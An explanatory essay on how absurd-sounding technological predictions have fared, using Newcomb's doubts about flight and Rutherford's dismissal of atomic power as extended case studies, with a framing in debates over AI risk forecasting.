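# The track record of technological predictions that sounded absurd

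## What makes a prediction sound absurd, and what would a fair record contain?

Technological predictions that sounded absurd are forecasts about a machine, a process or an industrial trend that people at the time dismissed as ridiculous or impossible. Some came true. In October 1903 the *New York Times* estimated, in a passage that IFLScience reprints, that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about two months later. Other predictions failed. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature in a tabletop cell, but most physicists soon rejected the claim, and no power source has come of it. Writers cite such cases because they bear on how much sounding ridiculous should count against a prediction.

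People give two opposite answers, today mostly in arguments about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice*, as quoted in the reply *Failures in technology forecasting?*, that confident denials by eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical of a technology "but not to bet our lives against it". *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same case with a story. The physicist Enrico Fermi first replied "Nuts!" to Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction, and he was wrong. The page concludes that first intuitions, even a renowned expert's, are a poor guide to drastic change.

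By contrast, many people have predicted disasters that never happened. John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, treats the fear of AI as the latest in a series that includes fears of poison gas, nuclear war and terrorism. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes with approval commentator Casey Mock's verdict that the forecasts of AI "doomers" have been "nearly without exception, wrong". Both sides of this argument rely on examples they chose themselves.

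### The absurdity heuristic

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2025 book, proposed the name "absurdity heuristic" for the mental shortcut of judging a claim improbable because it looks unlike anything familiar. He considered it the mirror image of the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging by resemblance. For example, people who hear that a man is shy and orderly guess that he is a librarian because he resembles one. Under the absurdity heuristic, the less an outcome resembles what usually comes of a given cause, the less probable it seems. On this account, people find both an egg that unscrambles itself and a machine that thinks absurd for the same reason.

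Yudkowsky offered this as a conjecture and reported no experiment. He also suspected that the reaction is stronger when someone wants to rely on the strange thing. A man who says he saw a little blue man in the street merely seems odd, but he would provoke a sharper response if he said the little blue man would catch him when he jumped off a cliff. Yudkowsky thought predictions of future technology often get this sharper response.

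Dismissing claims that sound absurd usually works. Most objects do not fall upward, so a person who dismissed every report of one that did would rarely be wrong, though helium balloons are an exception. *Absurdity Heuristic*, a short wiki entry on the site that hosts Yudkowsky's essay, calls this shortcut a form of "epistemic hygiene", a quick way to detect nonsense.

Judging claims by their absurdity may also be unavoidable. Scott Alexander, in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, defends his own mockery of Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. Suppose he had calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget. The calculation would assume that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could check that against earlier Saudi projects, but the check would assume that they have no secret construction technology,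 and his only reason for ruling that out would be that it sounds absurd. Every chain of reasons stops at some premise that seems absurd to doubt. Alexander concedes that this doesn't settle when to stop, since someone who rejects evolution because monkeys obviously cannot turn into humans has also stopped at such a premise, but too early.

The absurdity heuristic becomes absurdity bias when judging a claim absurd overrides better evidence. Yudkowsky names three conditions under which this happens, and he also claims that over recent centuries crying "Absurd!" has done worse than admitting ignorance.

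### What "absurd" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "absurd." Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people use it for claims that look implausible on the surface, claims that contradict a basic principle, and claims they give a tiny probability. A claim can easily fit one of these senses without fitting the others.

A claim can sound absurd simply because it is unfamiliar. Young children often judge unfamiliar events to be impossible. In *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025) asked 159 children aged four to seven about events such as owning a pet peacock or eating pickle-flavoured ice cream. Some children judged whether anyone *could* do these things, others whether anyone *ever had*, and both groups mostly answered no. The second question matters because a child might take "could"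 to mean "is allowed to", whereas "has anyone ever" doesn't ask about permission. One proposed explanation is that children ask themselves whether they know of anything similar having happened. Adults don't make this mistake about pet peacocks. They plausibly still make it about unfamiliar technologies, but the study did not test this.

A claim can also *conflict with known law*, as a perpetual motion machine does. This is a much more serious objection. Yudkowsky observes that, of all the twentieth-century events that would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth, none to his knowledge broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. A commenter replied that nuclear reactions did break the law as it was understood in the 1850s, and that physicists preserved it by counting mass as a form of energy. So conflict with an established law is strong evidence against a prediction,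 though the law may be wrongly formulated. Others can also check this objection, because the critic has to say which law the prediction conflicts with and where.

Finally, people can call a prediction "absurd" to mean that it is very unlikely, for whatever reason. They seem to stop distinguishing between reasons once they give a number. In the experiments of *Shades of Zero* (2025), participants could reliably tell impossible events from inconceivable ones. But when they rated likelihood from 0 to 100, impossible events averaged 5.0 and inconceivable ones 4.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Events that were merely improbable averaged 45.6, and probable ones 92.2. Someone who hears only "practically zero" therefore cannot tell why the speaker objects to the prediction.

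A verbal dismissal can also hide the probability the speaker has in mind. When Isidor Rabi asked his colleague Fermi what he meant by "Nuts!", Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when pressed, he said ten percent. One of Yudkowsky's commenters noted that the gap between ten percent and one percent is larger than it sounds. Suppose one of ten strange claims will come true, and one forecaster gives each claim a 1 percent chance while a second gives each 10 percent. On each of the nine failures, the first forecaster does slightly better, having put 99 percent on the right outcome instead of 90, and over nine claims that advantage multiplies to a factor of about 2.4. On the one success, the first forecaster put ten times less probability on what happened. Over all ten claims, the second forecaster comes out ahead by a factor of about 4.2. Calling things absurd feels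 safe because it is usually right, but the one miss here outweighs the nine correct dismissals.

Unfamiliarity alone can justify giving a claim about the distant future a lower probability, but not a very low one.

### The fourfold table

Whether strangeness is a good guide depends on how strange claims fared compared with ordinary ones, which takes a table with four cells.

| | Came true | Failed |
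|---|---|---|
| **Sounded absurd** | A heavier-than-air machine will carry a person | Cold fusion will supply power |
| **Sounded reasonable** | Weapons will grow more destructive after the First World War | A nuclear third world war is unavoidable |

The upper left cell holds *vindicated claims*, which were widely dismissed when made and later shown to be right in substance. The upper right holds *rightly dismissed claims*, which later evidence has not supported. The lower row gets less attention. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes how commentators after 1918 correctly reasoned that future wars would bring deadlier weapons, and hardly anyone remembers this as a successful prediction. The nuclear forecast comes from the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war that nothing could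 prevent. Mueller notes that this view was far from unusual.

Stories of mocked inventors all come from the upper left cell, and nobody collects stories of cranks whose machines did not work. Drawing a lesson only from the cases people remember is *survivorship bias*. The astronomer Carl Sagan illustrated it by observing that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown. Collections of failed predictions of doom are just as lopsided. Every forecast on Mueller's list failed, and he does not include any warnings that proved right for comparison.

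Sorting claims into the rows is hard because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. This bias makes successful predictions look more reasonable than they did to contemporaries, so the evidence that a claim sounded absurd has to date from before the outcome. The best protection is an *advance list*, a set of predictions written down before the outcomes were known, which lets a later reader count the misses along with the hits.

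### Counting

The full table would provide the *base rate*, meaning the share of all claims of a given kind that turn out true. Suppose that 100 predictions came true, of which 10 had sounded absurd, and 100 failed, of which 40 had sounded absurd. The base rate is then 10 in 50, or 20 percent, for absurd-sounding claims and 90 in 150, or 60 percent, for reasonable-sounding ones. If 990 absurd-sounding claims had failed instead of 40, their base rate would drop to 1 percent, even though the ten success stories would be the same.

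The same table gives a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. In the original numbers, 10 percent of the true claims sounded absurd and 40 percent of the false ones did, so the ratio is one to four. Someone who thought a claim was equally likely to be true or false should lower its probability from 50 percent to 20 percent on learning that it sounded absurd, which is a substantial drop but far from a refutation.

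*Failures in technology forecasting?* applies this reasoning to the stories themselves. Ord and Yudkowsky rely on the same few cases from flight and nuclear physics, which they probably found by looking for experts' mistakes or knew from others who had looked. Someone who searches the whole history of technology for four bad forecasts is almost as likely to find them if experts are right 99 percent of the time as if they are right 1 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and the stories are almost no evidence of how often experts are right. Four cases drawn at random would have been stronger evidence. The stories do refute the view that experts are always right when they call something impossible, which the reply suggests many people may hold without noticing.

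A base rate also depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases to which someone compares a new one. The Palladium essay looks at predicted techno-apocalypses and finds that civilization has survived every time. That result depends partly on which predictions it counts. The essay leaves out Christian millenarian movements because they awaited a world transformed by Christ, not destruction by technology, and it leaves out the Victorian worry about exhausted coal because the public never took it up. Those choices are defensible. But the essay also mentions smog, foul rivers and acid rain as real problems that wealthy countries solved with new equipment and regulation. A wider class, "this technology will do serious harm unless somebody acts", would include warnings about such problems, and the share that came true would no longer be zero. Anything truly new could be placed in several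 classes, and people in a dispute can usually find one that supports their side.

A fair record would separate, from the start, *capability claims* (that a technology will be able to do something) from *catastrophe claims* (that a technology or trend will cause mass harm). Flight and the chain reaction vindicated capability claims, whereas the failures on Mueller's list are mostly catastrophe claims, so the two camps are largely counting different things. Richard Hanania draws a similar line in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, where he grants that those who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right but denies that this vindicates those who predicted a transformed world. His second category is wider than catastrophe, since a transformation could be welcome, but here too success with one kind of claim does not automatically lend credit to the other.

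### What counts as coming true

Many predictions turn out right in outline but wrong in detail, and a lenient judge can count nearly all of them as correct. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, above all from the air. Bombers did wreck London, Dresden and Tokyo. But Palladium puts the war's toll at around seven percent of Europe's population, about the same share as in the Thirty Years' War, and estimates that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft caused less than a tenth of the deaths. A fair record would score Baldwin as right that air forces would devastate cities but wrong about the end of civilization, which was the main point of his warning. A prediction should count as "right in substance" only if it was right in the part that critics denied and that a listener would have acted on.

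That year Clement Attlee, later prime minister, predicted that civilization would perish unless nations restrained air warfare. They did not restrain it and civilization survived, so this forecast failed too. If they had restrained it, the forecast would have gone untested, and a fair record would have to list it as neither a hit nor a miss.

Forecasters can also excuse a failed prediction by saying that only the date was wrong. An article at Human Progress reports that Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who in 1968 forecast mass starvation within the following decade, still believed that only his dates were wrong. Stewart Brand, a former supporter, asked in reply how many years the world must go on without ending before people conclude that the reasoning was wrong. A dated prediction should be recorded as a failure if the date passes without the predicted event. If the forecaster then sets a later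 date, that should be recorded as a new prediction, and the forecaster should say when it too would count as refuted.

A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast given as a probability was sound. Mueller complains that people who give AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can announce, if everyone is still alive by then, that they were 90 percent right. The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to Fermi, whose 10 percent for the chain reaction may have been a sound estimate of something that then happened. We can, however, test a forecaster's calibration, meaning whether the things to which he gives 10 percent happen about one time in ten. Alexander recommends this test to anyone inclined to dismiss things as absurd. If the events you put at 1 percent happen a third of the time, you are giving up on strange ideas too soon. The test requires many forecasts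 from the same person, all written down beforehand.

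## Were scientists unreasonable to doubt heavier-than-air flight?

Simon Newcomb, a Canadian-American astronomer and mathematician, made the most detailed scientific case against the aeroplane. He wrote against the flying machine in September 1901 and again in October 1903, two months before the Wright brothers flew. He argued that a law of nature was an obstacle to flight that no known engine or material could overcome. His conclusion was wrong, but several of the difficulties he named were real, and engineers who believed in flight named them too.

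### Newcomb's case

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb expected readers to cite philosophers who had called things impossible that people later did. He replied that past wonders are a poor reason to expect one that people have long sought and never found. Mathematicians tried for thousands of years to square the circle before proving it impossible. But nobody had been looking for the great inventions of the nineteenth century. A person asked in 1800 to imagine the coming century would probably have named the flying machine, but not the railway or the telephone.

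Newcomb also thought that first impressions are a bad guide to which projects are absurd. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky, and enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the attempt absurd. Those same enthusiasts would have laughed at a plan to raise the tide in New York Harbor with dynamite, though he considered the two problems much the same.

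Newcomb's physical argument started from animals. Most fliers are small insects, and the largest is the condor, which weighs much less than a man and reportedly struggles to fly after a heavy meal. In his 1903 article, quoted at length in William Beaty's mailing-list post *Re: Newcomb's paper* (1999), Newcomb added that a flying machine must lift about 150 pounds of pilot as dead weight, while a bird is its own pilot. So the flight of birds did not prove that people could fly, and the lack of larger birds suggested that people could not.

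### The scaling calculation

Newcomb explained the limit on birds with the square-cube law. If a builder doubles every length in a flying machine, its wing area increases fourfold and its weight eightfold, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the load. His example was a toy that flies around a room carrying a button. Doubled in size, it would carry two or three buttons, and certainly no more than four. After enough doublings, it could not lift itself. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper item of the time, reprinted this passage from the 1903 article and called Newcomb's outlook "very gloomy".

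The arithmetic is right only if the larger machine flies at the same speed as the smaller one. The lift of a wing is

L = k × A × v²

where A is the wing's area, v is its speed through the air, and k depends on its shape, its angle and the density of the air. In level flight the lift equals the weight. When the weight grows eight times and the area four times, v² has to double, so the machine must fly √2, or about 1.4, times faster. At that speed each square foot of wing does carry twice the load.

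Suppose that Newcomb's toy weighs half as much as its button. The table gives all weights in buttons.

| Size | Weight of the machine | Load at the original speed | Load if speed rises 1.4 times at each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubled | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Doubled again | 32 | None, as it cannot lift itself | 64 |

*The Achievement of Flight*, the opening chapter of a history of NASA's work in aerodynamics, traces the v² in the formula to seventeenth-century experiments by Edme Mariotte and Christiaan Huygens and to Newton's *Principia* of 1687. Newcomb knew about it too. In the fuller version of his argument, a chapter of *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he explained that a slightly tilted plate will "bear any required weight" if it moves fast enough. But a few pages later he worked out the button example as if the speed were fixed.

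Newcomb had a better point about power, because flying faster takes more of it. The power a machine needs is the air's resistance multiplied by its speed. For a given shape and angle, resistance is a fixed fraction of weight, so doubling the machine's size multiplies resistance by 8 and the required speed by 1.4, and the machine needs about 11 times the power. Newcomb estimated that an engine of twice the size would give more than four but less than eight times the power. The larger engine would therefore fall short by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.8, and a builder who kept enlarging one design with one type of engine would eventually have a machine that could not fly.

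That limit rises as engines improve. A machine 64 times as heavy as a bird, with the same proportions, would be four times as long. It would have to fly twice as fast and would need twice as much power for each pound of its weight. The law also applied only to machines that kept the same proportions, and inventors didn't have to keep them. Newcomb conceded this to Alexander Graham Bell, who had pointed out that a builder could combine many small wings instead of enlarging one.

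### Engines, materials and landing

In the conclusion to his 1894 book *Progress in Flying Machines*, the engineer Octave Chanute had accepted the same law, that weight grows faster than wing area, but inferred only that experimenters should make their machines as small as possible. He estimated from tests of models that one horsepower could keep about 100 pounds in level flight on fixed wings, and that the engine could therefore weigh up to 50 pounds per horsepower if the structure and the pilot made up the other half.

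The lightest steam engines in use in 1890, counting the boiler, weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. Within a few years the inventor Hiram Maxim had built one that weighed 8, about a sixth of what Chanute's estimate allowed. Chanute estimated that a bird's flight muscles weigh about 20 pounds per horsepower in ordinary flight, so Maxim's engine produced more power for its weight than a bird's muscles do in sustained flight, though not in the short burst of take-off. Chanute's estimates left a wide margin, but he warned that climbing would take more power than level flight and that nobody had tested his estimates on a full-sized machine.

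These figures weaken Newcomb's argument from long failure. Centuries of failed attempts are good evidence that a thing is impossible if conditions stayed the same throughout. But no one who tried before 1890 had a light engine, so their failures were weak evidence about what inventors could do with one. In his post, Beaty recalls an analysis that attributed Newcomb's error mainly to the lightness of petrol engines and found that even an efficient steam engine would have been enough. He gives no reference for it, though Chanute's numbers support the same conclusion.

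Newcomb's second mistake was about materials. In 1901 he said that a man-carrying machine might become possible with a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board. A wing does not need such a sheet, because a frame can supply the stiffness and a light covering the area. Chanute expected frames of bamboo, light wood or steel, with cloth as the first covering. Decades earlier, *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* in *Scientific American* had similarly concluded that man would not fly until someone found a material as strong and light as a goose quill. That article was at least partly about flight by muscle power, for which requiring such a material was much more reasonable.

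Newcomb's worry about landing also depended on his unnecessary choice of a small, fast wing. He imagined a plate ten feet square carrying a man at a few hundred feet per second, and asked how the pilot could ever stop, since without speed he "falls a dead mass". But a wing with four times the area needs only half the speed to carry the same weight, and a curved wing or one set at a steeper angle needs less still. Chanute expected flying speeds of 20 to 40 miles an hour, or about 30 to 60 feet per second. He also described how a pilot might land as a bird does, by tilting the machine back so that the air slows it just before it touches the ground. Newcomb later wrote that he did not think even the most imaginative inventor had put a demonstrably successful method on paper. Chanute had put a method on paper, though he agreed that it was unproven and complained that most designers had "slurred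 over" the problem.

Newcomb also believed that any engine failure would be fatal because the machine would drop. Gliders were evidence against this, since an aeroplane whose engine has failed can glide down slowly if the pilot can keep it balanced. George Cayley, an English squire, had worked out the modern aeroplane's layout of fixed wing, body and tail by 1804, and in 1853 one of his gliders carried his coachman across a small valley.

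### What exactly did Newcomb rule out, and when?

Newcomb denied only that existing means could achieve flight. In the October 1903 article, as Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* reproduces it, he thought it "quite likely" that people would discover natural forces in the twentieth century that let them fly between continents faster than any bird. He thought flight would require a great discovery, such as a way to control gravity, and doubted that clever engineering would be enough.

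This makes Newcomb's position more careful than a flat "never", but his forecast was still wrong. The Wrights used no new force and no new material. Petrol engines were not new in 1903 either. Chanute had suggested in 1894 that they might suit flying machines better than steam, and the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont won a prize in 1901 by flying a petrol-driven airship three and a half miles and back in half an hour, as Chanute recounts in an article that Today in Science History excerpts. Newcomb was wrong that inventors were wasting their time with present means, which is the part of his claim that critics of flight would have acted on.

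Newcomb's most quoted sentence makes a stronger claim. It says that no machine built from known materials, mechanisms and forces can carry men long distances through the air, and that the demonstration is as complete as any in physics could be. The sentence is not in the 1901 article. Today in Science History and Beaty both date it to 1906, when it appeared in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, more than two years after the Wrights' first flights. The 1906 chapter reuses much of the October 1903 article, so the sentence may have appeared there first, but unless it is found there, it should not be presented as a forecast made before the Wrights flew.

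Other changes between the two versions show Newcomb growing more confident. He downgraded new natural forces from "quite likely" in 1903 to "not impossible" in 1906. In 1903 he wrote that he thought success would have to wait for progress of a different kind from invention, and by 1906 this was "quite clear" to him. The 1906 chapter still opens with Samuel Langley's failed trial as though it were the latest news, and it never mentions the Wrights.

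Newcomb is also said to have remarked even more bluntly, in 1902, that heavier-than-air flight is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". Today in Science History has found no original source for this quotation, and a similar line credited to the physicist Lord Kelvin is also disputed.

### Langley's failures

Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had done more than anyone in America to make flight a respectable subject. He recalls in Langley and Manly's *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight* (1911) that scientists and engineers had generally considered it a field for charlatans, so anyone who entered it found almost no experimental data.

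In 1891 Samuel Langley published measurements showing that one horsepower could keep about 200 pounds of flat plate in level flight at roughly 40 miles an hour. The figure left out the resistance of a frame and a pilot, and complete models did about half as well. Langley did not conclude that flight was certainly possible, because a machine would also have to take off, steer and land. In May 1896 his unmanned steam-powered model flew over the Potomac River. By his account, no earlier machine of any kind had stayed up for more than a few seconds.

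Samuel Langley then built a full-sized aircraft, partly with $50,000 from the War Department, according to Ptak (2009). A quarter-size model flew on 8 August 1903. On 7 October, a catapult launched the full-sized aircraft from a houseboat with his assistant Charles Manly at the controls, and it crashed into the river. A second attempt on 8 December also failed.

*Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, the *New York Times* editorial of 9 October, called the first trial a "ridiculous fiasco". The writer joked that Manly had worn a cork jacket to keep warm in the upper atmosphere. Given the editorial's tone, its prediction that the flying machine was one to ten million years away was probably a joke too. In an article on 22 October, Newcomb used the same failure to introduce a general argument against flying machines.

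An observer in October 1903 could reasonably have bet against Langley's next attempt, but the failed trial gave no reason to bet against everyone else's. Manly blamed accidents in launching, and he wrote that Langley considered the trials two more steps in a long series of experiments. Manly had designed parts of the machine and had a stake in its reputation, so his explanation needs some support from elsewhere. The memoir offers a little, reporting that in August 1907 a French aviator flew nearly 500 feet in a machine of what the Smithsonian called "essentially the same design". But the Smithsonian also had a reputation to protect, and the French machine was not Langley's.

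### What the Wrights had learned

Chanute had identified the hardest remaining problem nine years earlier, when he called equilibrium "the most important and difficult" one still unsolved. He found that almost every failed experiment had failed because the machine lost its balance. Air is full of gusts and eddies, and a bird corrects for them by instinct. He recommended that an experimenter learn to balance a glider in the wind before adding an engine. Once someone had solved this problem, he expected people to fly with fixed curved wings, "perhaps at no very distant day".

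*Some Aeronautical Experiments*, reprinted by HackerNoon, describes the Wrights' plan to glide from the tops of sand hills in light winds and to hold the glider on a rope in stronger ones, so that it hovered over one spot. They removed the tail, which they then thought caused more trouble than it was worth. They also laid the operator flat, which reduced the area his body exposed to the wind from about five square feet to one. They calculated that this change would save half a horsepower.

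The Wright brothers' main advance was control. According to *The Achievement of Flight*, they worked out how to steer and balance an aircraft by deflecting its wing and tail surfaces, as Wilbur had seen birds do, and they practised on kites and gliders before fitting an engine. On 17 December 1903 Orville telegraphed his father that they had made four flights from level ground against a 21-mile-an-hour wind. He reported that the longest lasted 57 seconds and that their average speed through the air was 31 miles an hour. That is about 45 feet per second, a small fraction of the landing speed Newcomb had imagined.

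### Which doubts were reasonable?

Doubt about control was reasonable until the Wrights flew, but Newcomb hardly raised it. He noted that a machine has no brain or nerves and that a man would have to supply them, but he argued mostly about weight, power and materials, where the published evidence was already against him. By 1894 anyone who read Chanute could see that engines were probably light enough, and in May 1896 a model flew. A scientist in 1903 could still reasonably have said that nobody knew how to keep a manned machine upright and that the solution might take decades, but not that flight needed a new metal or a new force.

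Doubts about usefulness were also reasonable, and people who believed in flight shared them. Newcomb thought that an aircraft would never do more than carry its owner. Chanute expected machines for three to ten passengers and was "quite certain" that they could never carry freight at anything like the rates of ships and railways. His reason was again that weight grows faster than wing area. Although Chanute correctly believed that aircraft could fly, his reliance on this square-cube law led him to underestimate how large they could usefully become.

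The first flights did not immediately give outsiders much new evidence. Ptak read the 1903 and 1904 volumes of *Popular Science Monthly* and was struck by how little they reported about the Wrights, although the magazine had given a page to Langley's failure. The brothers had not disclosed how their machine worked. Chanute enclosed French clippings in a March 1904 letter to Wilbur Wright, and the letter's editors note that the French press was then arguing over whether the powered flights had happened. A cautious reader that spring could still doubt the brothers' report, but had much less reason to doubt that somebody would soon fly.

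By 1908 neither doubt was reasonable. That October, *The Limits of Flight* (1908), in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, described almost daily cables about aerial navigation and a general belief that aviation had made great practical progress. The article was about Newcomb, who disagreed. He died the following year. About two years later, a young pilot named Atwood disproved his sentence about "long distances" by flying from St. Louis to New York by way of Chicago. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) printed Newcomb's argument beside its report of the flight and pointed out that the machine was made of metal, wood and canvas.

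## Were physicists unreasonable to dismiss the nuclear chain reaction?

The scientific case against atomic power looked strong in 1933, whereas the case against flight had already been weak in 1903. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who expected power from atoms were talking "moonshine". On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started a nuclear reactor in Chicago. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard said he thought of the principle behind it, the chain reaction, in the autumn of 1933. But he knew of no material in which it would work, and chemists did not discover the fission of uranium until December 1938.

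### What Rutherford said

Reports of Rutherford's speech differ on what he claimed. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as denying only that anyone could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* reports the same limit. In the next day's *Times*, as quoted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), Rutherford called proton bombardment "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and then dismissed anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms.

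Other versions drop the context. *Nature* called such expectations "the merest moonshine", and a cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) told New Zealand readers that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. The strongest version is in a 1939 biography, quoted in an editors' note in Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968). In that version, Rutherford says that physicists cannot control atomic energy to any commercial extent and are "not likely ever to be able to do so".

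The two versions have to be judged separately. The limited claim, that this method would not work, was true in 1933, but the forecast in the biography, that no method would work, was wrong. Rutherford may have said both, since a speaker can easily move from the first to the second.

### Why protons could not deliver power

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory, fired protons, the positively charged nuclei of hydrogen, at lithium. When a lithium nucleus absorbed a proton, it split into two helium nuclei and released about 17 million electron volts, far more energy than the proton had carried. (An electron volt is the energy an electron gains when accelerated through one volt.) Newspapers predicted that the discovery would end manual labour.

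Almost every proton missed, because nuclei are tiny and their positive charge repels protons. Badash and colleagues give the success rate as about one in 100 million. If the machine gave each proton a million electron volts, it would use 100 trillion electron volts for each success and release 17 million, so it would use about six million times as much energy as it released. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators at Berkeley, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship", but to break even, one proton in 17 would have to hit.

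Europhysics News (2011) judges Rutherford's "moonshine" remark correct for a single reaction and says that only a chain reaction changes that conclusion. Many physicists agreed with Rutherford at the time, including Isidor Rabi at Columbia University. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote practical atomic energy seemed.

The Russian theorist Lev Landau was more careful. When he was asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he said it seemed so with charged particles, but that one would be "all set" if somebody found a reaction in which neutrons triggered the release of more neutrons. James Chadwick, another of Rutherford's colleagues, had discovered the neutron in 1932. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. Landau's answer was better than a plain dismissal because he named the discovery that would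 prove him wrong.

### Did Rutherford privately think otherwise?

*Advent calendar #23* quotes the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and that his public denials were a deliberate policy to "disguise and postpone" a devastating weapon.

Rutherford did worry about such a weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes his fear that people would release the energy of the nucleus before they had learned to live in peace, and he said something similar at a public meeting in 1916. Around 1930 he suggested to Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. Hankey took this seriously, though Badash and colleagues think it may have been idle talk on Rutherford's part.

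There is little evidence that Rutherford deliberately hid the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, though he seems to have kept an open mind about neutrons. In a lecture in January 1936, he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy, which is what a chain reaction does. He would hardly have said this if he wanted to hide the possibility. He had also reassured an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that atomic disintegration was nothing to fear, because if it were feasible it would have happened long ago on so ancient a planet.

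### How a chain reaction works

A chain reaction solves the problem of cost because each reaction supplies the projectiles for the next. In uranium it goes like this:

1. A neutron enters a uranium nucleus.
2. The nucleus splits into two lighter nuclei and releases about 200 million electron volts. This splitting is called fission.
3. The split also frees neutrons, about 2.5 on average.
4. Some of these neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium, and some disappear into nuclei that do not split. The rest split more uranium nuclei, and the cycle repeats.

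Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After n steps, one fission has led to

N = kⁿ

fissions in the latest generation. If k is 2, the numbers run 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A physicist's recollection on Web of Stories puts the result at a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty, and suggests that fifty would be enough to explode most of a chunk of uranium. Fifty is too few. It gives about 10¹⁵ fissions, which would use up less than a millionth of a gram. About eighty doublings are needed to reach the number of nuclei in half a kilogram.

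A chain reaction dies out if k, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, is below 1. At k = 0.9, a thousand fissions dwindle to about five after fifty generations, while at k = 1.1 they grow to about 117,000. A power reactor holds k at 1. With 2.5 neutrons per fission, this requires 40 percent of the neutrons to split another nucleus.

The size of the uranium block also matters. By the square-cube law that troubled Newcomb, a larger block has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. Below the critical size, too many escape for a chain reaction to continue.

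### Szilard's idea

In a 1960 tape recording, Szilard recalled how he had thought of the chain reaction. In 1932 he had read *The World Set Free*, an H. G. Wells novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and had regarded it as just fiction. In September 1933 he read about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers. Soon afterwards, while crossing a London street, he realized that if some element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. His reasoning was correct from the start, but he did not yet know which element would work.

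Badash and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which Szilard first went to Rutherford with a scheme that used charged particles. Helium nuclei would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more helium nuclei. Nearly all of these particles would have missed their targets, just as Cockcroft and Walton's protons did. Rutherford was exasperated, and Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that he had been thrown out of the office. The rejection may have turned Szilard towards neutrons, in which case Rutherford rejected a different idea from the one that later worked.

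### The patent

Szilard began filing patent applications in March 1934. He later assigned the one on chain reactions to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and the patent office did not publish it until 1949. It does not contain a design for a reactor or a bomb.

The main example alternates two reactions:

carbon-12 + double neutron → carbon-13 + neutron

beryllium-9 + neutron → beryllium-8 + double neutron

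The "double neutron" was a hypothetical particle made of two neutrons bound together, which nobody had observed. Even if it had existed, each reaction in this chain would have produced only one projectile for the next, so k could have been at most 1, and any loss would have stopped the chain. Each round would have released about 3.3 million electron volts, roughly a sixtieth of what one fission releases.

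Szilard also suggested a branching chain, in which a beryllium nucleus absorbs one neutron and emits two ordinary ones. The number of neutrons could have doubled at every step, but the reaction absorbs about 1.7 million electron volts, so the neutrons come out with less energy than went in and soon have too little to continue the chain. Szilard also described how the heat would drive a turbine, although he knew of no fuel that would produce it. In the final version, of April 1935, he wrongly claimed that a chain required two kinds of neutron.

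A passage in the March 1934 application, omitted from the published patent, came much closer. It described chains of ordinary neutrons in unstable elements and named uranium and thorium as examples. Szilard considered these elements unstable because they give off helium nuclei, but that does not show that a neutron would split them or that they would then release more neutrons.

### Were the doubters wrong in 1934?

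A physicist who read the patent in 1934 could reasonably have put it aside. It depended on undiscovered particles and an unidentified fuel, and its main examples would not have worked.

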